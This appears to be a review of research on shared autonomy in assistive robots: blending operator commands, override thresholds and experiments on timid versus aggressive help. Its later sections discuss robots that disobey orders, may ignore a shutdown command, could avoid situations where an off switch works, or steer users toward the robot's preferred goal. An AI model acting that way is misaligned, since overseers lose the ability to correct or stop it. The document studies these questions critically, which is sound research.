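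Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimisation. It assumes that the machine will learn the true goal at the next time step. The machine then needs only V_g, the lowest cost of finishing for each goal separately, and it averages these costs:

V(b) = Σ b(g) V_g(x)

Learning the goal at once is the best case for the machine, so the estimate is never higher than the true expected cost. With a simple cost function, the system could recalculate its help 50 times a second.

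The drawback of hindsight optimisation is that it always assumes the goal will be known in a moment, so it gives the machine no reason to gather information about it. If the mug stands directly in front of the box, the machine moves the arm straight ahead, whereas a method that accounted for the value of information might swing it to one side, where the two goals would call for different inputs.

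Javdani and colleagues consider this drawback acceptable. The operator keeps steering, so the machine usually gets evidence without seeking it, and people get frustrated when a machine keeps asking for information. The argument is weaker for people who can give only occasional commands, for example with a single switch. The method also assumes that the operator has one fixed goal and steers as if the machine were not helping. The second assumption fails when someone lets the machine lead, as a few of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants did.

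### Changing the command as little as possible

A designer can also start from what the operator would do and look for the smallest change that makes it acceptable. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, did this with a mathematical guarantee. In their main example, a wheelchair must reach the exit of a room without hitting a randomly moving vacuum cleaner.

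Five people steered a simulated chair around a grid. From each person's commands, a program estimated how often that person would go left, right, up or down for every combination of chair and vacuum cleaner positions. On an 8 × 8 grid, one participant's habits gave a 0.546 probability of reaching the exit safely. Cubuktepe and colleagues required at least 0.7. Their algorithm looks for new probabilities that meet the requirement while making the largest single change as small as possible:

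minimise the largest |new probability − operator's probability|, subject to P(safe arrival) ≥ 0.7

The largest change was 0.03, so if the person would turn left half the time in some situation, the corrected chair turns left between 47% and 53% of the time. An earlier method by members of the same group needed changes of up to 0.15. Small corrections are probably enough because the chair makes many moves on its way across the room, and the benefits add up.

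This method blends probabilities instead of averaging the commands. An equal mixture of "left" and "right" sends the chair left half the time and right half the time, never straight into the pillar, though a chair that chose again at every step might still switch back and forth. The value of α matters less here than in ordinary blending because the algorithm first works out the corrected behaviour, then calculates what the machine must contribute, given α, to produce it.

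The amount of override therefore depends on how strict the requirement is. In a second example, a simulated drone patrolled three regions while avoiding enemy aircraft. When the drone needed a 70% chance of reaching the next region safely and could take 80 time steps on average, the largest change was 0.054. When it needed a 90% chance and had only 20 steps, the largest change was 0.598, so in some situations the drone behaved very differently from its operator.

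The guarantee covers the model, and the real room may differ from it. A required success probability of 0.7 also permits failure in three trips out of ten. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that it takes 1,060 recorded commands to be 99% sure that the estimated chance of success is within 0.05 of the person's true figure. They assume that the person always gives commands with the task's requirements in mind and does not adapt to the help. If an operator grew careless because the chair seemed safe, their behavior would no longer match the recorded habits.

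*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2022) limits how often the machine overrides the operator instead of how far it departs from the command. In the first method, the machine may replace the operator's action up to a fixed number of times per task, and after that it has to accept whatever the operator does. It learns by trial and error where its interventions help most.

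Their second method subtracts a penalty, λ, from the machine's score for every override. Since nobody knows in advance what λ should be, the program adjusts it towards a permitted rate, c:

new λ = old λ − step size × (c − I)

I is 1 if the machine has just intervened and 0 if it hasn't. With c = 0.1, each intervention raises λ by 0.9 of a step, and each action left alone lowers it by 0.1 of a step. The increases and decreases balance when the machine intervenes in one action out of ten.

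According to Tan and colleagues, Schaff and Walter's rule minimises interventions while keeping performance above a set level, which suits a task with a known safety standard. Tan and colleagues' own rule instead maximises performance while keeping interventions below a set level, which suits a user who knows how much interference is tolerable. Reddy and colleagues' learned rule stays as close to the operator's action as it can without accepting a much worse result.

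Tan and colleagues tested their methods on two video games with simulated players, so they have no evidence yet about whether fewer overrides make people more satisfied. Counting overrides also treats a slight correction and a complete reversal as equal. A hard budget can run out at a bad time. If the limit is ten, a spacecraft that needs an eleventh correction to land will not get it.

### A separate share for each direction

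Bowman and Zhang's separate shares cover six directions, three for position and three for rotation. They were concerned with rules that raise α as the robot's hand approaches an object. Such a rule takes control of the wrist away from the person just when they have finished positioning the hand and want to start turning it, perhaps to grasp the mug from the side when the machine has planned a grasp from above.

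Their rule calculates two possible shares in each direction. One, R, depends on how close the robot's hand is to the goal, and the other, H, on how close the operator's hand is. (A camera tracks the operator's hand, and the robot's hand may be ahead of it or behind.) For position, both use the same formula:

share = 1 − erf(distance left / distance at the start)

The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1, so the share is 0.16 at the start, 0.48 halfway and 1 at the goal. The final share lies between the two:

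α = H + B × (R − H)

B is the operator's estimated willingness to accept help, from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot's hand has covered 90% of the distance in one direction and the operator's hand has covered half. Then R = 0.89 and H = 0.48. The machine's share is 0.58 when B = 0.25, and equal to R, or 0.89, when B = 1.

Bowman and Zhang infer B from the operator's pace, using a psychological theory of how people speed up and slow down as they approach a goal. B is highest when the operator is moving slightly more slowly than the machine would, and falls to zero when the operator shows no sign of changing pace or is far faster than the machine. This measures willingness indirectly, and they did not check it by asking people whether they wanted help.

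In a pilot study, 10 volunteers used the tracked arm to move kitchen utensils from a holder to a bin. The experimenters added a delay and made the machine's targets slightly wrong. People finished significantly faster with separate shares than with a single share. Their success rate was also higher, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.092). The executed movements followed the operator's much more closely, though almost any rule that gives people more control would do that.

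Bowman and Zhang expect a single share to do as well or better where the machine's plan is reliable, where the task needs little rotation, or where the controls have only two or three axes, as a wheelchair joystick does.

### Probabilistic versions since 2025

Song, Du and colleagues (2025) return to Trautman's problem in *Robot Trajectron V2*. They point out that many probabilistic systems built since his paper centre a single bell curve on the user's current command, which reduces them to ordinary blending. Their system uses a neural network trained on 900,000 simulated trips around obstacles. For each situation, the network produces several possible manoeuvres, such as going left or right, with a probability and a bell curve for each.

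The operator's command then changes the probabilities of the manoeuvres, as it did for the two routes around the pillar, and shifts the centre of each curve:

new centre = old centre + K × (command − old centre)

K = σ / (σ + variance of the control device)

With variances of 100 and 300, K is 0.25, the same human weight as before, but the second variance now has a physical meaning. A brain implant with a noisy signal has a high variance, so its commands get less weight than those from a good joystick.

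The system also assigns zero probability to any path that hits an obstacle. This solves the problem of the person who steers straight at the pillar, because the system can no longer choose a path 45 centimetres from its centre. This protection requires an accurate map, and the tests used stationary obstacles.

Song and colleagues had people drive a simulated robot with a keyboard. They compared their system with no assistance and with hindsight optimisation plus a force that pushes the robot away from obstacles:

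| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Hindsight optimisation with repulsion | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Robot Trajectron V2 | 97.3% | 0% | 2.7% |

The new system eliminated collisions, but some trips now went unfinished. Hindsight optimisation performed poorly, as the middle row shows, but the repulsive force may have contributed as much to that result as the method itself. The new system's gain over no assistance is also small, because people driving alone already succeeded on about 19 trips in 20.

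Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, keep linear blending, but their machine plans an action for every possible goal and blends in the average of those actions, weighted by each goal's probability. This resembles Javdani and colleagues' method, except that it averages actions rather than costs. If two goals lie on either side of an obstacle, the averaged action can point straight at the obstacle. The machine's share of the blend depends on the gap between the two highest goal probabilities, so the machine contributes least when those two goals are equally likely.

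Their main addition is a way for the operator to sense what the machine has predicted. While confidence is low, the arm resists movement by an amount that depends on direction:

resistance = d₁ − d₂ × cos(angle from the machine's preferred direction)

If d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, the resistance is 1 in the machine's preferred direction, 2 at right angles to it and 3 in the opposite direction. Above a confidence threshold, the arm pulls instead of resisting. An operator using an ordinary game controller cannot feel these forces, but can see that the arm moves slowly in some directions and quickly in others.

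Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, used the arm to pick up stationery. They finished faster with plain blending than with no assistance, which supports the practical case for blending. But when they had to switch back and forth between objects, their commands and the machine's disagreed more under plain blending than with no assistance. Adding the directional resistance reduced both completion time and disagreement, and 10 of the 12 preferred it. The lower disagreement is hard to interpret, because disagreement falls both when the machine predicts the person's intent better and when the person gives in to the machine.

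## Theory: when acting against a command is worth the risk

Jain and Argall's machine starts helping at a confidence of 0.3, while a machine following the aggressive curve they compare it with takes over at 0.4. Designers often choose such thresholds by judgement, but they can instead use decision theory to derive them from the benefit of a correct override and the harm of a wrong one.

### The break-even rule

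Suppose that overriding a command gains g if the machine's prediction is right and loses l if it is wrong, compared with doing what the operator said. If the prediction is right with probability p, overriding pays on average when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × l. Rearranging gives

p > l / (l + g)

If a correct override saves the user of a robot arm 4 seconds and a wrong one wastes 6, the machine should override only when p, the probability that the override is correct, is above 0.6. If a wrong override wastes nine times as much time as a correct one saves, the threshold is 0.9. Taking over at 0.4 makes sense only if a mistake wastes at most two-thirds of the time a success saves. That seems unlikely when the operator has to notice the mistake, stop the arm and steer it back.

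The rule also depends on how well the machine's confidence is calibrated. If a correct override saves 4 seconds and a wrong one loses 6, a machine that reports 0.9 confidence but is right six times in ten will save nothing on average, although its reported confidence implies a saving of 3 seconds per override.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) applied this reasoning to office software. His program, LookOut, read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four outcomes, which depend on whether the program acts and whether the user wants it to. Acting instead of not acting changes the value by g when the user wants the help and by −l when the user doesn't.

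These values change with circumstances. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window is then more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is then worse. LookOut let users enter their own values or set the thresholds directly.

LookOut mostly acted when the user had given no command, so its mistakes were distractions. An assistant that overrides joystick commands needs a larger l, because the operator may have to fight the assistant.

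### Asking first

Horvitz's program had a third option, which was to ask. Suppose a question costs k whatever the answer, and the person always answers correctly. Asking is better than following the command when p × g > k, and better than overriding when (1 − p) × l > k. The single threshold therefore becomes two, and the machine should ask when

k/g < p < 1 − k/l

With g = 4 seconds, l = 6 and k = 1, the machine should ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.83:

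| Probability that the prediction is right | Follow the command | Ask | Override | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −4.0 | Follow |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Ask |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | Override |

The figures are average seconds saved. If a question takes longer than gl/(g + l), here 2.4 seconds, asking is never the best choice and the single threshold of 0.6 applies again. A question in the middle of a short reach could easily take that long. A question is easier to justify before the arm pours hot water, because the possible loss is much larger.

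LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. Moving a robot arm forward between the mug and the box is a similar compromise.

### Correcting someone who is usually right

Some assistants check each command and reverse those that look like mistakes. Whether this helps depends heavily on how often the person makes mistakes. BCI, Decoded (2026), in *When a brain interface should undo a command*, a newsletter article prompted by a study of automatic undo from brain signals, gives the calculation. Let e be the share of commands that are wrong, t the share of wrong commands the checker detects, and f the share of correct commands it flags by mistake. If both kinds of failure cost the same, the checker helps only when

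e × t > (1 − e) × f

Suppose 5% of commands are wrong, and the checker detects 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100 commands, it repairs 5 × 0.8 = 4 and spoils 95 × 0.05 = 4.75. The person would be better off without it. The same checker gives very different results for other people:

| Wrong commands per 100, before | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong commands per 100, after |
|---|---|---|---|
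| 1 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 5.15 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 5.75 |
| 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 8 |

The checker breaks even when the user's error rate is f/(t + f), which is 5.9% here. It could help someone with a severe tremor but hinder someone with a steady hand. It could also start to hinder a user who improves with practice.

At a 5% error rate, the checker flags 8.75 commands in 100, and 4 of those are mistakes. A flagged command therefore has a 46% chance of being wrong, just below the 50% that the break-even rule requires when g and l are equal. If repairing a wrong command did twice as much good as spoiling a correct one did harm, the checker would be worth using.

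The machine could also ask the person before reversing a command. For every 100 commands, it would ask 8.75 questions, correct 4 mistakes and reverse no correct commands. Asking is worthwhile if a question is less than 46% as bad as a mistake. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot designed to preserve people's ability to reach their goals, and predicts that it would sometimes ask for confirmation for this reason.

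The calculation assumes that reversing a wrong command produces the right one. This is true of a switch with two positions, but a machine choosing among five objects may replace one mistake with another. Reversal also has to be possible, which it isn't once a robot arm has spilled something.

### Learning what the person wants

A machine that helps the same person for weeks can use past commands to judge the latest one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether such a machine should do as it is told.

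In their model, the person gives an order at each step, and the robot carries out either that order or some other action. The person and the robot have the same objective, but only the person knows exactly what it is. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features:

value = θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + …

For a robot arm's route, the features might be its length and its distance from a glass of water. The robot has to infer the weights, θ, from the person's orders. These are imperfect, with the person choosing better actions more often than worse ones:

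P(order) ∝ exp(value of the ordered action / β)

When β is close to zero, the person nearly always gives the best order, and when β is very large, the person's orders are almost random.

Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. They define the autonomy advantage as

Δ = average value of the robot's action − average value of the ordered action

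A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to gain any advantage. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct, choosing the best action under its average estimate of the weights never makes Δ negative. This is because the robot can always follow the order, and departs from it only when its evidence favours another action. Complete obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake.

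Suppose someone wants coffee every morning but presses the tea button by accident on 20 mornings out of 100. A robot that obeys every order makes the right drink 80 times. A robot that has learned the person's preference makes coffee every morning and is right all 100 times, though it disobeys 20 orders.

In simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 features, a robot that inferred the person's preferences did better than an obedient one. Its eventual advantage was larger when the person made more errors, but took longer to appear because that person's orders were weaker evidence of their preferences.

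### When the model of the person is wrong

Now suppose the person really wants tea after a bad night's sleep, and the robot's model has no feature for sleep. The orders are the same as before, but the obedient robot is right 100 times and the one that always makes coffee is right 80 times, which is 20 fewer instead of 20 more.

A feature missing from a robot's model can make it disobey every time. For example, a robot arm might have a short, a medium and a long route to a mug, of which only the medium one avoids a glass of water. If the person orders the medium route but the robot's model includes only length, any weight it puts on length will favour either the shortest route or the longest, so no amount of evidence will make it choose the medium one.

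In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to the person should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

The robot's behavior also depends on how it estimates the weights. A maximum-likelihood estimate uses the weights that make the person's orders most probable, without assuming beforehand that some weights are likelier than others. If the size of the weights is capped, a robot using this estimate follows the first order whenever some set of weights could make that order the best one. Its actions also stay the same if the designer has misjudged β, whereas the theoretically optimal robot's actions can change.

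Milli and colleagues turned this early obedience into a test for missing features. The robot obeys all of its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the actions often differ, the model is probably missing features, and the robot obeys from then on. In simulation, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

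Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that some errors would pass the test. Suppose a robot's software treats setting a cup down and dropping it as the same action, and always performs it as a drop. The robot would appear to predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial period, but would drop every cup afterward.

The theory also assumes that the weights stay fixed, which fits a lasting dislike of spills better than the choice between a mug and a box. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

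### Waiting for a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U, while the robot has only an estimate. Switching off is worth zero.

A person who always decides correctly allows the action only when U is positive, so

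value of waiting = average of max(U, 0)

Waiting for the person is never worth less than acting or switching off. If the robot gives a 0.9 probability to a gain of 4 and a 0.1 probability to a loss of 6, acting at once is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.0 on average. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, because the person prevents the loss. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave the off switch working. A robot that was certain of the gain would get nothing from waiting. In Horvitz's terms, waiting here is a question that has no downside and always gets the right answer.

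But people sometimes give the wrong answer. If they do so with probability ε, the value of waiting falls to 3.6 − 4.2ε, and the robot does better by acting at once when ε exceeds about one in seven. This threshold is higher when the robot is less certain. If gain and loss are equally likely, waiting is best until the person is wrong two times in five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has good information about what it should do and the child doesn't.

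Their own calculation uses a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

advantage of waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is how steeply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value. P(correction) is the chance that the person reverses what the robot would have done. A designer can give the robot a stronger incentive to wait by making it less certain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the same two requirements for deference: calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person.

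### Replies to the off-switch game

Researchers disagree about whether a robot should ever ignore an error-prone person's order to shut down. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Milli and colleagues consider such disobedience a feature, while Carey considers it a bug.

Carey argues that people most need an off switch when the robot's reasoning has gone wrong. In one of his examples, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot counts a large loss as a large gain. In half of those cases, the person loses 50 points because of the error. This lowers the average result by 2.5 points, on a task that can earn at most 2. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing will gain points. If the switch bypasses the robot's reasoning and stops it directly, the person can earn 0.9 points on average.

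He therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module with code that engineers can verify. He accepts that this is not a complete solution, since a faulty robot might avoid situations in which the switch works. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that no single reward function can make a robot satisfy all of the standard conditions for accepting correction in every setting. The paper proposes making deference a separate objective that outranks the task.

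*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that the original result depends on the robot making only one decision, the person making no mistakes and feedback taking no effort. In the paper's example, a household robot asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug or touch a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but would need so much attention that it would be practically useless.

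The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the machine knows which version its code suits. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code is worth:

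| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always waits for permission, the person should refuse on version 1, where the average result of running the code is −1, and agree on version 2, where it is 2. The overall average is then 1, but it rises to 1.75 if the machine runs older code without asking and waits only with newer code. Overriding the person's veto is therefore sometimes the best policy, even when the person reasons perfectly.

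Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make the decision alone. Assistive teleoperation rarely fits this condition, because the operator knows which object they want, while the machine may have a better view of the object's handle. In some of Garber and colleagues' examples, giving the person more information makes it best for the machine to defer less often.

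Communication could solve the file-deletion problem, but the person has to understand what a question means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a broken shelf bracket. A fast grasp is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 if the bracket is broken. The supervisor can't see the sensor data and puts the chance of a broken bracket at 30%. By her estimate, the grasp is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points on average, so she would approve it.

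Asking loses 100 points but could avoid a loss of 840. The robot should therefore ask if the chance that the supervisor would want to stop a hazardous grasp is above Horvitz's lower threshold, k/g, which here is 100/840, or about 0.12. But asking helps only if she takes the question as a warning. If she sees it as routine, she will approve, so the robot has no reason to ask and goes ahead with the grasp. Tong recommends making such questions credible, or rare enough to be informative. If an assistant asks too often, its supervisor may stop treating its questions as warnings, in addition to losing a few seconds on each one.

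### Steering people who will give way

In Milli and colleagues' model, the person's preferences define the right answer, and only the orders can be wrong. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) considers people who choose the wrong goal, for example by picking an unstable grip or stacking a heavy item on a fragile one. It assumes that the robot knows the better goal and has to decide how hard to push for it.

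In their model, the robot makes every movement itself and uses the joystick input only as evidence of what the user wants. Each user has an adaptability between 0 and 1, which is the probability of switching to the robot's goal after seeing where the robot is heading. (They call this α, but it is not the machine's share.) The robot is given neither the user's goal nor their adaptability, so it estimates both as it moves. If it heads right and the user keeps pushing left, its estimate of the user's adaptability falls.

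The robot then chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward. In the experiment, the better of two bottles was worth 11 points and the other 10. Each step on which the robot visibly pursued a different goal from the user's carried a penalty of 0.32 points. Four such steps lose 1.28 points, more than the one point the better bottle adds. The robot keeps pursuing its own goal if it expects the user to give way soon, and otherwise does what the user wants. Without the penalty, it would ignore the user completely.

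Fifty-one people used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table, three times each. One group had a robot that always followed the user's preference, another had one that always went for the "better" bottle, and the third had the adaptive robot. With the adaptive robot, 12 of 16 people switched to the robot's bottle at least once, and 9 did so on the last trial. With the robot that followed preferences, 15 of 17 people kept their original choice throughout.

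Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in the robot that never gave way. It was not significantly lower than trust in the robot that followed preferences, but with groups this small the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) also reports better performance with comparable trust, in experiments on joint manipulation and on navigating around people.

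The improvement in performance is harder to interpret because the experimenters asked each person which bottle they wanted first, and then designated the other one as better. The bottles stood symmetrically, and the robot gave no reason for its preference. The experiment shows that many people give way to a persistent robot, but not that they benefit. The participants also had little reason to care which bottle went first, so people with a real preference might resist more.

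Such steering disregards the user's choice, and the model gives that choice no value of its own. It penalises disagreement to preserve trust, so users who resist less have less influence. The robot could mistake someone who stops pushing because their hand is tired for an adaptable user. In simulation, even users with an adaptability of zero sometimes ended up at the robot's goal, because the robot was almost there by the time it inferred that they would not switch.

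Steering is easier to defend when it changes how people reach their goal but not the goal itself. A person who wants the mug loses little if the robot replaces an unstable grip with a firm one. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a robot guide dog that refuses a blind owner's command to go because it isn't safe. The owner presumably wants to arrive unhurt and would agree with the refusal if they knew of the danger. Another example is a robot that refuses to fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. This refusal goes against the owner's goal, since the owner already knows about the alcoholism and still wants the beer.

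The break-even rule can take account of this. Let c be what a person loses by having the machine decide for them, whether or not it decides well. A correct override then gains g − c and a wrong one loses l + c, so the threshold becomes

p > (l + c) / (l + g)

With g = 4 and l = 6, the threshold is 0.6 when c is 0 and 0.8 when c is 2. When c is 4 or more, no level of confidence justifies an override. For a change of grip, c is probably close to zero. For the beer, c may well be larger than g, although people who worry about the owner's health would put g higher than the owner does. The only downside of telling the user that a grip looks unstable is k, the burden of a question, and the user still makes the choice.

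## Controlled experiments: what happens when the machine takes more or less control

To use the break-even rule, a designer needs to know how much a correct override saves and how much a wrong one loses. In 2012 Dragan and Srinivasa ran an experiment that gives a rough estimate of both. They compared timid and aggressive assistance on easy and hard tasks, with the machine right about the person's goal in half the trials and wrong in the rest.

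### Timid and aggressive help on the same tasks

Eight students, four men and four women, steered a robot arm by moving their own arms, which a body-tracking system followed. Two objects stood on a table, and the student always had to grasp the farther one. That object was within comfortable reach in the easy tasks and about as far away as the tracking system allowed in the hard ones.

In trials with correct predictions, the experimenters told the machine which object the student wanted. In trials with wrong predictions, they made it predict whichever object was nearest the student's arm, so it was wrong until the arm came closer to the intended object than to the other.

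Both modes based confidence on the distance to the predicted object. Timid mode kept the machine's share of control below 1, while aggressive mode gave the machine full control once confidence passed a threshold. After practising without help, each student did all four kinds of task in both modes, for a total of 64 trials.

The average trial took about 28 seconds. Trials with wrong predictions took 30.1 seconds longer than trials with correct ones, a larger difference than the 22.9 seconds between hard and easy tasks. Trials in aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer than trials in timid mode. However, the predictor was wrong half the time, and few engineers would build one that inaccurate, so this result is a poor guide to aggressive assistance in general.

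Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive mode would be faster overall if the machine were wrong in less than 16% of tasks. They do not give the gain and the loss separately, but these two figures are enough to reconstruct them. Let g be the time that aggressive mode saves when the prediction is right, and l the time it loses when the prediction is wrong, both compared with timid mode. Half the predictions were wrong, so

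(l − g) / 2 = 19.4

and at the break-even point

0.16 × l = 0.84 × g

Solving the two equations gives a loss of about 48 seconds and a gain of about 9. A wrong takeover therefore cost about five times as much time as a right one saved. The 28-second average and the 30.1-second effect of wrong predictions then give an approximate time for each combination:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
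|---|---|---|
| Timid mode | 17.5 s | 19 s |
| Aggressive mode | 8.5 s | 67 s |

These times are reconstructed from rounded averages, and any of them could be off by several seconds. Still, a wrong prediction hardly mattered in timid mode, while aggressive mode was fastest when the prediction was right and by far the slowest when it was wrong. Aggressive mode would save about 6 seconds per task on average if the machine were wrong in 5% of tasks, but would lose about 5 seconds if it were wrong in 25%.

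An error rate of 16% corresponds to a break-even probability of 0.84. With losses like these, a confidence threshold of 0.4 for taking over would be much too low, even if the machine's confidence were perfectly calibrated.

The 16% is an average over easy and hard tasks, which probably have quite different limits. When the prediction was right, the two modes took about the same time on easy tasks, so nearly all of the saving must have come from hard tasks, where the saving would be about 18 seconds. For a reach the person already finds easy, there may be no error rate low enough for a takeover to save time.

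The limit also depends on the kind of error. Dragan and Srinivasa deliberately chose errors that the student could correct, and nothing spilled or broke. A machine that persisted in its error would need to be right more often. But a machine that based its confidence on the path instead of the distance would have taken over less often in the wrong trials, and the loss would have been smaller.

They had also expected the best mode to depend on difficulty and correctness together, with aggressive assistance better on hard tasks when the machine was right and timid assistance better on easy tasks when it was wrong. The statistical test for this gave p = 0.11, above the 0.05 threshold they had set for significance. But on hard tasks with right predictions, all eight students were faster in aggressive mode. If the modes were equal, all eight would be faster in the same mode in only about one of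 128 experiments.

### What the students preferred

The students marked their preference for each kind of task on a seven-point scale, with one mode at each end. In a shorter report on the experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa write that all the students favoured aggressive mode on hard tasks when the machine's prediction was right, and that they clearly preferred timid mode when it was wrong. The students were split on easy tasks with right predictions.

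Preferences generally followed the time differences, with a correlation of 0.66, but this means that time accounted for less than half of the variation in preference. Some students strongly preferred aggressive mode on hard tasks although it had saved them little time, because they liked its precision. Others chose timid mode on easy tasks although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Some of those who liked having control still admitted that aggressive mode was more helpful. (The printed sentence has them preferring aggressive mode, which must be a slip.)

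After seeing the machine make a mistake, students said they did not trust aggressive mode and could not tell from the arm's motion whether the machine was right this time. Every student saw both right and wrong predictions, so this distrust may have lowered their opinion of aggressive mode even in the trials where it worked. People might like aggressive mode better if they used a machine that was right 95% of the time.

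Students quickly pushed back against a wrong takeover. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest detecting this struggle by comparing the direction in which the machine would move the arm with the direction in which the arm is moving. The two agree for most of the movement when the machine is right but soon diverge when it is wrong, so the machine could use early divergence as a signal to back off.

They describe a wrong takeover as easy for the user to notice and remedy, which seems inconsistent with a loss of 48 seconds. Perhaps students noticed the mistake at once but needed a long time to bring the arm back and start again. The published results do not break down the lost time by stage, so it is unclear how much time an early warning would save.

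In the 2013 journal version, Dragan and Srinivasa add "the particulars of the user" to the factors that should determine how much control the machine takes. On easy tasks, students doing the same task with the same machine wanted different amounts of help, which supports this addition.

### Difficulty as an explanation for the earlier disagreement

Dragan and Srinivasa used their results to reconcile the two earlier studies. You and Hauser's reaching tasks were hard, and the autonomous method was much faster, so people liked it. In Kim and colleagues' tasks, the manual and autonomous modes took about the same time, so many people preferred to stay in charge.

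The explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways too. You and Hauser had 22 novices use a mouse to control a simulated arm with six joints in cluttered scenes. They tested five methods:

- moving each joint directly
- moving the arm's tip and letting the computer work out the joints
- the same kind of control with a filter that looks ahead for collisions
- a force that pushes the arm away from obstacles
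- a motion planner that finds its own route

Each novice used only one method, so each method had four or five users and nobody could compare them. Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that people "preferred" the planner therefore means only that those who used it rated it highly. Kim and colleagues' participants, who had spinal cord injuries and used a real robotic arm, may have felt more strongly about being in charge than novices trying a simulation.

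All three methods that avoided obstacles made people feel noticeably less in control than the two basic ones, but the planner still scored well on perceived safety, cooperativeness and overall satisfaction. Hauser's *Cooperative motion planning for human-operated robots* also reports that people using the planner had one-twelfth as many collisions as people who moved the arm's tip directly. They apparently did not mind giving up some control, at least during the experiment.

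Near-full autonomy also did so well here because the user showed the planner where to go, so it never had to infer whether the target was a mug or a box. The planner could still choose a bad route, but there was little chance of it pursuing the wrong goal. That removes most of the 48-second loss that Dragan and Srinivasa's students suffered.

A larger experiment from the following year supports the same conclusion. In *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping*, Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 48 adults to one of four ways of controlling a real two-armed robot with a mouse. Each person had 10 minutes to pick up as many objects as possible in each of three settings, presented in varying order: a cluttered table, the same table with fragile vases added, and a narrow shelf.

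| What the operator did | What the robot did | Average number of objects grasped |
|---|---|---|
| Dragged the gripper all the way | Followed at once | 3.7 |
| Placed one intermediate position after another | Moved to each in a straight line | 3.1 |
| Set the final grasp | Planned a route that avoided collisions | 6.2 |
| Chose or adjusted a suggested grasp | Suggested grasps and planned the route | 6.1 |

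Route planning raised the total by about two-thirds and reduced serious collisions, even though the planner itself caused seven. Leeper and colleagues take this as evidence that autonomy can help without being perfect.

But more autonomy did not always help. Moving in straight lines between chosen positions gave no advantage over dragging the gripper, and people found it the most boring of the four methods. Having the robot suggest grasps as well as plan the route brought no overall gain either. Some operators trusted the suggestions too much and accepted grasps that then failed. The robot had checked that its arm could reach a grasp without collision, but not that the object would stay in the gripper. Others trusted the suggestions too little and adjusted good grasps into bad ones.

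Leeper and colleagues had also expected more autonomy to make the work less mentally demanding. They found no significant difference in mental demand between the four methods, even though people with route planning got much more done.

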